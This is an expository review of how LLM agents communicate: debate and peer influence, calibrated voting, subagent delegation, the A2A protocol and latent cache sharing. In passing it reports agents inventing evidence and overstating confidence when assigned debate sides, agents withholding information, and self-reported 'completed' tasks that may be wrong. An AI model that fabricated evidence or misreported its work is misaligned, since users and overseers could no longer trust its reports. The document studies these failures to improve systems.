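| What the peer provided | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
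| A claim that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| Generic text that solves nothing | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A plausible wrong explanation | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The questions came from cases that GPT-4o had gotten wrong, so the rates don't show how often this happens in normal use. But a specific wrong explanation persuaded all three models the most, while generic text made DeepSeek less likely to accept the answer.

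In these cases the receiver has all the information but misjudges whether to trust it. Often it seems to follow the majority instead, in which case it adds little to a vote. When Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right, the agent's accuracy was 6% with none, 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three. In the logic puzzles, agents that started in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents in a wrong majority corrected themselves 34% of the time if they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but those running on the weaker Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time in one team.

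Instructions also affect how agents argue. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate whether a text contained a mistake, with a third agent as judge in some procedures. The baseline was the stronger model working alone. When the debaters had to defend opposite sides, they invented evidence and overstated their confidence, and four of the six pairs scored 14 to 45 points below the baseline. When they had to reach a consensus, they dropped useful disagreements and also scored below the baseline on average. Only debaters who had to add missing evidence and concede correct points beat the baseline on average. These debaters also had to quote the source, and an exact-match check on the quotations gave the judge some reason to trust them.

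Agreement in a transcript may also be weak evidence of what agents concluded. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions. The models saw one another's initial answers and replies. When told to be friendly, they reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies, compared with 10–19% when told to be hostile. Yet in over 90% of comparisons between a model's initial and final choices, the two were the same. If a program ended a debate once the agents said they agreed, its stopping point would depend largely on the tone they had been told to use.

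### Why independent answers are worth more

Reading a partner's reasoning also changes how strongly agreement indicates a correct answer. Suppose two agents each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options, both are right 49% of the time and both choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If the second agent copies the first, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time. An observer who sees only the final answers can't tell these cases apart, and the same difficulty arises in an information cascade.

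Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DarkForest*, designed a system around this problem. Three agents answer without seeing one another's work. A program extracts each answer, converts equivalent answers to one form and groups agents that gave the same one. It then scores each answer *z* that at least one agent gave:

$$\text{score}(z) = R_z \times \sum_i w_i \, f_i \, d_i \, (0.5 + c_i)$$

The sum covers only the agents that gave the answer.

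| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $w_i$ | How often agent *i* was right on examples with known answers |
| $f_i$ | A penalty if its output was badly formatted |
| $d_i$ | A discount if its answers are correlated with those of another supporter |
| $c_i$ | Its confidence, from 0 to 1 |
| $R_z$ | How often an answer with exactly these supporters was right on the known examples |

The system divides each score by the total to get its belief in each answer. Li and colleagues call this belief "posterior-like" because it combines estimated weights and isn't derived from a full model of how the agents make errors.

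Suppose agents A and B answer X, and agent C answers Y. All three outputs are well formatted and have a confidence of 0.5, so the format and confidence terms equal 1. On 98 known examples, A and B were each right 59 times, and C was right 79 times. The system calculates reliability as (right answers + 1) / (examples + 2), which gives 0.6 for A and B and 0.8 for C.

A and B run on related models. When they agree, they are right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for either alone. The discount is the fraction of the remaining gap to certainty that their agreement closes:

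$$d = \frac{0.8 - 0.6}{1 - 0.6} = 0.5$$

If the known examples also include too few cases where A and B give one answer and C gives the other, the system uses the same default *R* for both answers, and *R* cancels out.

| Method | Belief in X | Belief in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Count the votes | 2/3 = 67% | 33% |
| Weight by reliability | 1.2/2.0 = 60% | 40% |
| Also discount A and B for correlation | 0.6/1.4 = 43% | 57% |

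With the discount, A and B together count as one agent, so C's answer leads because C has the better record. But the result is sensitive to the estimates. If the known examples had given an *R* of 0.6 for A and B and 0.4 for C, X would lead again with 53%.

Another language model, the coordinator, then receives the question and the candidate answers, along with each candidate's supporters and belief, but not the agents' reasoning. It can choose any candidate or work out a new answer. A final check replaces its choice with the top candidate if that candidate has enough supporters, a high enough belief and a large enough lead. The settings for mathematics required a lead of 25 points. In the example, Y leads by 14, so the coordinator's answer would stand.

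The system needs the discount even though the agents never communicate, because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, they may share training data.

### What DarkForest gained, and from what

Li and colleagues compared DarkForest with six other methods, using small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Debate | Majority vote | DarkForest | Best other method |
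|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.4 | 71.8 | 76.8 | 71.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.0 | 68.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.9 | 53.0 | 58.4 | 55.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 35.9 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 40.4 |
| FinQA (finance), final answer | 3.7 | 6.3 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| FinQA, calculation steps | 1.3 | 3.3 | 11.3 | 8.7 |
| LegalBench | 57.6 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

DarkForest's largest claimed improvement over the strongest rival was on FinQA, where it scored 11.3% compared with the rival's 8.7%, reported as a relative gain of 30.7%. It also used up to 6.5 times fewer tokens than methods with heavy communication. On MMLU-Pro, it used 5,900 tokens per question, compared with 24,600 for one such method and 5,100 for a majority vote.

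Majority voting and DarkForest both withhold reasoning, so that can't explain the difference between their results. On MATH, the difference came almost entirely from calibration, which uses 100 examples with known answers to estimate how reliable each agent is. Equal weights gave 71.2%, and weights based on each agent's record gave 76.8%, the same as the full system. Removing the coordinator made no difference, so the best result on this test didn't require any agent to read anything from another.

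On LegalBench, the score was 65.2% with equal weights, 66.6% with agent records, 67.2% with all the calibrated terms, and 68.0% with the full system, including its coordinator and final check. With the coordinator but not the final check, the scores were 75.4% on MATH and 65.6% on LegalBench, both lower than with no coordinator. The coordinator sometimes rejected well-supported answers, and the final check restored them.

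To test the effect of withholding reasoning, Li and colleagues varied what the coordinator saw on GPQA. The coordinator scored 40.0% with the usual summary of beliefs, 40.0% when it also received short summaries of the agents' reasoning, and 36.7% with their full responses. The full responses raised total token use by 46%.

These percentages can't come from all 198 GPQA questions, so the researchers probably used a subset. If they ran each question once, the subset had 30 questions or a multiple of 30, and the score was one to six questions lower with full responses. That difference is too small to show that reading the reasoning did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

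## Coding and research agents that report back in summaries

Agents in a debate all work on the same question, but coding and research tools more often divide a job among agents. A lead agent splits the job into parts, starts a *subagent* for each part and combines their reports. Each subagent has its own *context*, the text a model works from when it decides what to do next, so it can read a great deal without filling up the lead's context. However, the lead then depends on what the subagent includes in its report.

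Developers disagreed early on about whether this tradeoff is worthwhile. On 12 June 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised against building such systems. The next day, Anthropic described one it was already running.

### One question and its handovers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) explains how its language model, Claude, researches a broad question, such as one about the semiconductor shortage. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, since the system cuts off the lead's context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then writes a task for each subagent, usually three to five in all. The subagents search the web in parallel, judge what they find and send back condensed findings. The lead either orders more research or writes the report. Finally, a citation agent finds the passage in the documents that supports each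 claim in the report.

| Handover | What passes on | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| User to lead | The question | The decision about stock, unless the user mentions it |
| Lead to subagent | A description of one task | The lead's reasons for dividing the work this way |
| Subagent to lead | Condensed findings | Most of what the subagent read, searches that found nothing, and its reasons for rejecting sources |
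| Lead to user | A report with citations | Findings that the lead left out and conflicts that it settled |

In early versions, the lead's instructions were often too short. When it wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that a subagent needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

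Information lost when a subagent reports back is harder to notice. Suppose a subagent reads that supply has recovered for the newest chips but not for the older types used in cars. If it reports only that supply has recovered, the lead agent can't tell from the report that an exception is missing. The lead would look further only if another finding contradicted the report.

Anthropic recommends a partial remedy for large results such as code or data. The subagent saves its work to a file and sends the lead a reference to it, so that other agents can open the original instead of relying on a summary. Access to the original records also helped the reviewer in Ao and colleagues' planning test.

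### The gain and its price

On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic published neither the scores nor the set of questions. In the one example it gave, the task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

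In Anthropic's data, a multi-agent system also uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times for the single agent). Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on a problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

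The 90.2% therefore doesn't measure how much the team would gain over a single agent with the same budget. *ToMAS* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that the simpler system generally performs better when both have equal computing resources. But a single agent can't always use the larger budget well. Once the material exceeds what one model can take in, the model has to discard or compress some of it anyway, and separate contexts let a team read more before it has to do the same.

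### Choices that nobody has made yet

Cognition's argument against delegation concerns products whose parts have to fit together. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines a lead agent building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The lead asks one subagent to build a moving background with pipes and another to build a bird that moves up and down. The first misunderstands and makes a background in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. The lead then has to combine two parts that don't belong together.

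Giving every subagent the original task as well would tell the first one which game it was working on, but the subagents could still miss context. Yan points out that real tasks are rarely a single sentence. They develop over a conversation, and the lead has usually looked things up before it divides the work. If the user said early on that the game must run on old phones, the final request may not repeat it. Yan therefore recommends sharing agents' full traces, including their actions, instead of individual messages.

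Even then, the two subagents may produce a bird and a background in different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Nobody had chosen a style when the lead divided the work, so even a complete record up to that point could not have included one. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions". An agent that draws a bird also decides how detailed the game's drawings are, whether or not it writes this down.

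If a design leaves five such choices open, each with two equally good options, two agents that choose independently have a 1 in 32 chance of agreeing on all five. Copies of one model will do better where they share a default, but they may not share one for every choice. The lead could also set conventions in advance for the choices it can foresee, but many come up only once the work has started.

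Yan prefers a single agent that works through the parts in sequence, so that it can see the background it has drawn when it draws the bird. For jobs too long for one context, he adds a second model that condenses the history into key details, events and decisions. He says this is hard to get right, and Cognition has trained a smaller model for it. His design therefore also relies on a summary, but the summary covers decisions the agent has already made, and no other agent is making conflicting ones in the meantime.

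Dividing even a single edit between models can cause errors. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file to match. According to Yan, the small model often made the wrong edit because of very slight ambiguities in the description. By 2025, developers more often let one model both decide on the change and make it.

### Why searching is more forgiving than editing

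Cognition's advice and Anthropic's system conflict less than they seem to, because the advice mainly concerns coding and the system mainly does research. Reading a web page doesn't change it for anyone else. If two subagents run the same search, the team wastes tokens, but both reports remain usable. An edit to one part of a program changes what the other parts have to work with, and two edits that are each correct can break the program together, as with the cached prices.

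A search task also specifies what the subagent's report has to contain. An agent asked to name a company's board members can leave out nearly everything else it has read, because the lead agent needs only the names. A coding agent often can't tell which of its choices another agent's code will depend on, so even a careful summary may omit some of them. Research findings are also easier to check one by one, because each can come with a source.

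Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, followed this division in June 2025. Yan notes that its subagents usually answered a question about the program and wrote no code, and that the main agent never worked in parallel with them. The main agent got its answer without keeping the whole investigation in its context.

Some research questions are more like editing, though. Suppose one subagent reports a company's sales for the calendar year and another reports a rival's sales for a financial year that ends in June. Both figures are right, but the lead can't compare them directly, and it may not notice if the reports leave out the dates. Anthropic's lead also can't steer its subagents while they work, and the subagents can't coordinate with one another. Anthropic says its design doesn't suit jobs with many dependencies between agents, and most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel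 than research does.

### One writer with several advisers

Ten months later, Cognition partly changed its position. By then, models had become better at using tools and at summarizing what they know for a collaborator. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that several agents can now usefully work on one program as long as only one writes the code and the others contribute reviews, advice or plans. He still considers large groups of freely negotiating agents mostly a distraction.

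In Cognition's review process, Devin writes a change and a separate agent, Devin Review, examines it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. Yan says the review works best when the reviewer starts without any of Devin's context.

He gives two reasons. The first is that the reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question something that the author accepted because the user asked for it, such as an insecure design. The second is that the reviewer has a short context, while hours of work have filled the author's with instructions, files and failed attempts, and models tend to overlook details in long contexts. The author then uses its fuller knowledge to sort the reviewer's findings. Without this step, the two agents could get stuck in a loop or override what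 the user wanted.

Cognition did not publish a comparison with a reviewer that had the author's context, so the figures don't show how much the clean start contributes. They also don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses or how many of its reports are false alarms. An average of two bugs per change could mean that the reviewer is thorough or that Devin's code has many bugs. The explanation is still plausible, because in question answering, too, agents that have read one another's reasoning no longer provide independent checks.

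Cognition shares more than a summary when an agent asks for advice. It let a fast, inexpensive model do the work and consult a stronger model, which it called a "smart friend", in difficult situations. Cognition first had to work out which part of its context the weaker model should pass on, because a bad choice would leave the stronger model giving advice based on an incomplete picture. Its engineers found it reasonable to copy the whole context across and have the weaker model ask a broad question, such as what to do next.

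The two arrangements suit different jobs. A reviewer sees the finished code, which contains most of the evidence about its bugs. An adviser has to suggest a next step, which depends on what the user wants and what the agent has already tried, and little of this is visible in the code.

Even with full context, the stronger model tended to invent a theory about the contents of an important file the weaker model had never opened, instead of telling the weaker model to read it. The weaker model also had to recognise when it needed help, and Cognition's SWE-1.5 was not good enough at this for the arrangement to work well. Yan reports real gains in the hardest cases when Claude and GPT models consulted each other, but gives no figures.

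Larger jobs still need delegation. A manager agent in Devin can divide a project among several child agents, coordinate them and combine their results. Managers often gave overly detailed orders about code that they hardly knew. They also assumed that the child agents knew everything they did, so they had no reason to include that information in their instructions. The child agents didn't pass on discoveries that affected other agents' work unless Cognition specifically arranged it. Yan attributes this to the models not having been trained in settings where such messages were necessary.

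### Summaries against full traces

Cognition's evidence comes from its own product, so independent tests matter. An ideal test would give the same unfinished job to two groups of agents, one with a summary of the earlier work and one with the full trace. A third group might get the summary padded with irrelevant text, to separate the effect of length from that of content.

Several experiments come close to testing this. In Xia and colleagues' experiment, short messages about a code change prevented most of the failures, but the researchers did not compare the messages with full traces. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents did worse when they could see their partner's edit history. Li and colleagues compared summaries with full responses on science questions and found no clear difference.

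These results are evidence against a general rule that sharing more of the trace is better. They don't refute Yan's original argument, which was about decisions recorded only in the trace, because science questions involve few of those. An edit history also shows only what the partner changed, not why, so it isn't a full trace. If agents had seen the reasons, they might have overwritten less of their partner's work.

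### How often delegated work fails between agents

In a broader study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected the complete records of 1,642 runs from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building multi-agent systems. Human experts first read 150 records closely and developed a list of failure types from them. They refined the definitions until different annotators labelled the same record in nearly the same way. A language model then applied the list to the full collection.

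The list, called MAST, has 14 types of failure in three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| System design | An agent ignores its assigned role, repeats steps, or loses part of the conversation |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent withholds information, ignores a partner's message, or doesn't ask about an unclear request |
| Checking the result | Agents stop too early, or check the result badly or not at all |

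Misalignment between agents accounted for 32.3% of the failures, and for 36.9% in a subset of 210 runs. The other failures arose outside the cooperation between agents, so most of them would remain even if agents could see more of one another's work.

The figure only roughly measures the problems caused by limited access. The misalignment category also includes agents whose actions contradict their own reasoning, which an agent working alone can do too. On the other hand, MAST counts a lost conversation history as a design failure, even though it leaves a partner without information it once had. The percentages also depend on the frameworks and models in the collection, which date from 2025 or earlier.

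*ToMAS*, which builds on MAST, treats misalignment as a failure to keep track of other agents' roles, knowledge and intentions. Cognition's managers are a good example. *ToMAS* adds that agents often exchange messages successfully but still fail to combine what they have learned. In a case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence. A condensed report makes this mistake easier because it may not show how much evidence supports its conclusion.

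However, records of failed runs don't show how often the same problems occur in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes another classification, based only on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. One of its stated limitations is that it doesn't cover everything that may go wrong in successful runs. If agents ignore each other's messages just as often when they succeed, ignoring messages may not cause the failures.

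### Agents with different owners

A company that runs all its agents can share full traces among them, but this usually isn't possible for agents that belong to different companies. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets such agents delegate work to one another. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists among its goals that agents can exchange information without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. By April 2026, more than 150 organisations supported the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), though supporting A2A doesn't necessarily mean using it widely.

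Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains the protocol through a planning agent that needs a driving route and asks another company's agent for it. The exchange uses four kinds of object:

| Object | Contents | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | Who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in | The vendor's agent offers route planning |
| Message | Text, files, web addresses or structured data | A request for a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport without tolls |
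| Task | An identifier, a current state, a history and any results | "Working", later "completed" |
| Artifact | The product of the task | The route |

The planner first fetches the card from a fixed address on the vendor's website. It then sends its message, and the vendor's agent either replies at once or opens a task. While the task is running, the planner can check its status repeatedly, keep a connection open for updates, or have the vendor's agent notify it. The task may end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It may also pause because the vendor's agent needs more input or permission. The planner doesn't learn which map service the vendor's agent consulted, which model it runs on or what other routes it considered.

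A2A's task states describe the progress of the work, not what either agent believes or intends. This makes A2A closer to Singh's public commitments than to FIPA's language, which defines messages by agents' mental states. An outsider can see that an agent has reported a task as completed, whatever program the agent runs on.

Owners have good reasons to want this separation. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* mentions private data and intellectual property. An agent's memory may contain customer records, and its instructions and tools may be what the company sells. A common format also saves work. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) explains that without one, businesses would have to build each connection between different companies' agents themselves, and that a shared standard makes it easier to change suppliers. The related Model Context Protocol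 (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A connects it to other agents.

The A2A protocol doesn't establish whether the other agent has done its work well. "Completed" is the vendor's own description, and a route reported as toll-free may have a toll. Agents decide where to send work by reading the list of skills on another agent's card, but this is a weak guide too, and Ghumare compares the examples in the list to advertising copy. Version 1.0, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as the first stable specification, added signed cards. A signature can show who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent has the skills it lists. According to the news site Forkast, A2A also doesn't define how agents should resolve conflicts.

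A common format also doesn't ensure that agents communicate the right information. Cemri and colleagues found misalignment even among agents that shared a framework and communicated in ordinary language, and concluded that message standards such as A2A would not be enough to prevent it. If a manager agent wrongly assumes that its subagent has been told about a deadline, it will leave the deadline out of an A2A message too.

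*Distributed Agent Reasoning Across Independent Systems With Strict Data Locality* (Vaughan and Vaughan, 2025) describes a small prototype in which agents at separate organisations exchange short summaries in plain language. A clinic, an insurer and a network of specialists each run an agent on their own invented data, and a code replaces the patient's identity. The prototype uses its own software, not A2A. Vaughan and Vaughan call each message a "lossy projection" of what its sender holds. They ran the system by hand only a few times and did not measure its accuracy or test its security, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence of how well it performs.

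In the sample run, the clinic asks whether the insurer covers treatment for a patient with moderate knee pain. The clinic's record says the symptoms have lasted 12 weeks, but its agent leaves the duration out of the message despite instructions to report it. Under the specialists' guidance, knee pain counts as moderate only after about six to eight weeks, so their agent can't check the clinic's description. The omission probably did no harm in this case, since the clinic was proposing only "conservative management", which the guidance recommends before anything more invasive.

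The phrase "conservative management" may have caused a different problem. The insurer's agent replied that the plan did not cover it. Yet all three plans in the insurer's data cover a course of physiotherapy, which the specialists' guidance includes under conservative management. The insurer's rules list physiotherapy but not the broader term. A full trace might have cleared this up, but privacy rules could forbid the clinic from sending one. Asking the clinic what the term meant would have been enough. A2A has a state for this, in which a task waits for more input, but the insurer's agent would first have to notice that the term was ambiguous.

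## Language models that exchange hidden states instead of text

The clinic's and insurer's agents had to communicate in words because they belonged to different organisations and might have run on different models. A company that runs several copies of one open model can instead copy one agent's hidden states, the numbers it has computed, into another agent. Researchers call this *latent communication*. ToM2Vec used a partner's hidden states only in training, but latent communication systems transfer them while the agents work. Comparing these systems with ones that exchange text is the most direct way to find out what agents lose by using words.

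### How one model passes its state to another

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and sends it through a stack of layers, each of which revises the list. The list at a given layer is the token's *activation*, or hidden state. From the activation, the layer computes two shorter lists, a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, the layer also computes a query *q*, compares it with the keys *K* of all the tokens so far, and takes a weighted average of their values *V*:

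$$\text{Attention}(q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *d* is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, so the tokens whose keys best fit the query contribute most. The model stores the keys and values in the *KV cache* to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

A cache is far larger than the text it comes from. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, stores 14,336 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 1,000-token document is about 29 megabytes, while the document itself is a few kilobytes.

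*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced LatentMAS, which passes caches between copies of one model without extra training. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn.

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions. Instead of choosing a token, it takes the activation from its last layer, multiplies it by a fixed matrix so that it resembles an ordinary input, and feeds it back in.
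2. The planner repeats this for up to 80 steps. Zou and colleagues call the resulting activations latent thoughts.
3. The system copies the planner's cache from every layer and places it in front of the critic's own cache. The copy covers both the text the planner read and its latent thoughts.
4. The critic can now attend to this material as if it had processed it itself. It adds its own latent thoughts and passes its cache to the refiner, which does the same for the solver.
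5. The solver writes the answer, the only text that any of the agents produces.

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. They report up to 14.6% higher accuracy than single models and teams that exchange text, with 71–84% fewer output tokens and about four times the speed. Typical accuracy gains were smaller. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B rose from 96.4% with text to 98.6% with LatentMAS, while the larger Qwen3-8B fell from 99.1% to 98.8%.

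Other methods transfer activations rather than caches. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* describes a method that pauses a model partway through its computation, merges in another model's activation and then resumes the computation.

### What text leaves out

The main argument for latent communication is that text omits the alternatives a model considered for each token. CIPHER, a 2023 method that Zhang and Emu (2026) describe in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, instead sends an average of the input vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the sender gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, the receiver gets a 60/40 mixture of their vectors. Interlat, the system in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), sends the last-layer activations from an agent's whole message and trains a small adapter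 to help the receiver interpret them.

Zou and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, one latent step can be as expressive as about 236 tokens of text in Qwen3-4B and 471 in Qwen3-14B. They also prove that LatentMAS loses nothing in the transfer between agents, because the receiver produces the same output as if it had received the earlier agent's outputs directly.

Neither result shows that text leaves out anything the receiver needs. A sender can state its confidence in text, for example as 60%. If the receiver is a copy of the sender and has its full prompt, it can recompute the cache for that prompt, so sending that part of the cache saves time but adds no information. Only the latent thoughts cannot be recomputed from text.

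Most of a larger message can also go unused. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* analyzed a four-agent system and found that the hidden states left most of the available space effectively empty.

Wenzel (2026), in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, tested whether the information that text loses matters. Wenzel used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When a hidden state was converted to text and back, 88% of the features were replaced by different ones. A simple classifier identified the concept in a message 80.4% of the time from text and 99.4% of the time from the features, even when the features were compressed.

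However, the latent channel matched but never exceeded text on cross-lingual concept tasks, and adding latent features to text did not improve results. Wenzel, who had expected an advantage, concluded that the lost features mostly or completely encode surface form rather than meaning that matters for the task.

Deng, Liu and Zhu later cite this as a finding that the latent channel matches text but never exceeds it, without mentioning the kind of task. Wenzel's result is narrower, and Wenzel calls for harder tasks with more complex concepts. Text also conveys a word's meaning in another language well, so the latent channel had little room to do better on these tasks.

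### Four versions of the same message

A team that does better with latent messages than without them may not be benefiting from their content, because the extra input alone could change how the receiver works. In July 2026, Zhang and Emu tested this in LatentMAS by changing the message just before it entered the receiver and keeping everything else the same.

| Version | What the receiver gets |
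|---|---|
| None | No message |
| Another problem's | A message that the sender produced for a different problem in the same test, of similar length |
| Self-generated | A message that the receiver produces for itself through the same channel, with the same amount of computation |
| Real | The message that the sender produced for this problem |

If $U$ is the receiver's accuracy with each version, the total effect of the real message splits into two parts:

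$$U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

The first part is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the additional effect of content about the right problem. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Test and model | Problems | Total effect | Effect of another problem's message | Additional effect of the right content |
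|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge (science), Qwen3-4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics), Qwen3-4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

In the first row, receiving a latent message made the smaller model worse at school mathematics (−6.17), and the right content made up for most of the loss (+5.17). Judging only by the total of −1.00, a reader would conclude that the channel did almost nothing.

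On MATH-500, more than half of the 15.00-point gain (8.33 points) remained when the message was about a different problem. Zhang and Emu do not establish why. One possible explanation is that the test cut off the receiver's answers at 2,048 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong, so any message that made the model write less would have raised its score.

The self-generated message tests whether the receiver needed another agent. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2 points lower with the real message than with its own, so the useful content could have come from thinking longer without a partner. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B scored 10 points higher with the real message than with its own, which suggests that a separate agent did help. All the agents in LatentMAS are copies of one model, so the separate agent is a copy with different instructions.

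These samples are small. Zhang and Emu ran the MATH-500 problems only once with each model, so the 15-point gain is nine more correct answers out of 60. The 95% confidence interval is 0.42 to 12.50 for the 6.67 points attributed to the right content, and 2.50 to 20.00 for the 10-point advantage over a self-generated message. The experiment shows that a total can hide opposite effects, but it doesn't measure those effects precisely or explain why they reverse between the two models on GSM8K.

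### When the receiver needs the message

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran a larger version of the swap, with 500 problems per condition and five runs of each. They first used standard tests that the receiver could solve alone. They compared their results with the 2.8% average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported for the four-agent version of LatentMAS, which they treated as 2.8 percentage points.

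In all seven comparisons across three sizes of Qwen3, using the right problem's cache instead of another problem's made a smaller difference than this. The largest difference was 1.52 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where Zhang and Emu had estimated 5.17 points. The two studies used different problems and settings, but Zhang and Emu's small sample may well have exaggerated the effect.

Comparing a real cache with a cache of zeros can overstate what the real cache contributes. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Qwen3-8B lost 14.7 points when Cheng and colleagues replaced every number in the cache with zero, but only 0.4 when they swapped in the cache from a different question. A cache of zeros still takes up room in the receiver's attention and may disrupt it, so the larger drop doesn't show that the receiver used the message.

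The results changed when only the sender had the necessary facts. For each example, Cheng and colleagues invented four pairings of a name and a signal word, such as "invyqqz" and "zevrlel", and showed them only to the sender. The receiver had to choose which of the four names went with a given word. Qwen3-8B got every answer right in three runs of 500 when it received the real cache, but only about 24% right, roughly chance, when it received a cache of irrelevant pairings. Four other models from three families also did far better with the real cache.

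The same test gave very different results for other systems. KVComm passes on only some of the layers, here 11 of 36. Cache-to-Cache (C2C) uses a trained program to translate one model's cache for another.

| System | Real cache | Another example's cache | Irrelevant pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| C2C | 23% | 23% | 21% |

With LatentMAS, the receiver often used the cache even when it came from a different example. In those cases, 64% of the receiver's answers matched the answer to the other example, so it did worse than chance. The channel gave no indication that the facts belonged to another question. The test detected no transfer through C2C, but C2C is designed for two models that read the same input, so this test is outside its intended use.

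Text would have been enough for this task. Qwen3-8B again got every answer right when the researchers put the pairings directly into the receiver's prompt. They included this condition only to check that the task was solvable, not to compare the two channels, and a list of four pairings is very easy to put into words.

How much of a cache the receiver needs also depends on what information it already has. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B send a cache to a copy of itself, with part of the cache set to zero. When the receiver could also read the question, it scored 88.3% on GSM8K with only 10 of the cache's 288 groups of keys and values intact, compared with 91.7% with all of them. When it could not read the question, its accuracy was still low with 150 groups intact. Text summaries can likewise leave out nearly everything the receiver already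 has.

### Replacing a cache or adding to it

Engineers also have to decide how to insert the sender's state into the receiver. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) compared two ways, for both caches and activations. The sender read a passage containing a short answer, and the receiver, a copy of the same small model, read the passage with the answer blanked out. In the cache tests, the receiver answered 18% of 200 questions without help and 66.5% when it could read the full passage.

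Deng and colleagues first replaced each of the receiver's keys with the nearest of 6,000 keys that the model had produced while reading other passages. Accuracy fell to zero, although the substitutes were quite similar to the originals. Inserting the model's own exact keys restored the full 66.5%, so the procedure itself worked. In six other models from three families, accuracy with the nearest substitutes never exceeded 0.8%.

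The softmax step may explain this. Suppose two tokens score 10 and 9, which gives them 73% and 27% of the attention weight. If a small error in the keys changes the scores to 9 and 10, the wrong token gets most of the weight. Activations don't go through softmax directly. Each layer adds its own result to the activation it receives, so a small error tends to stay small.

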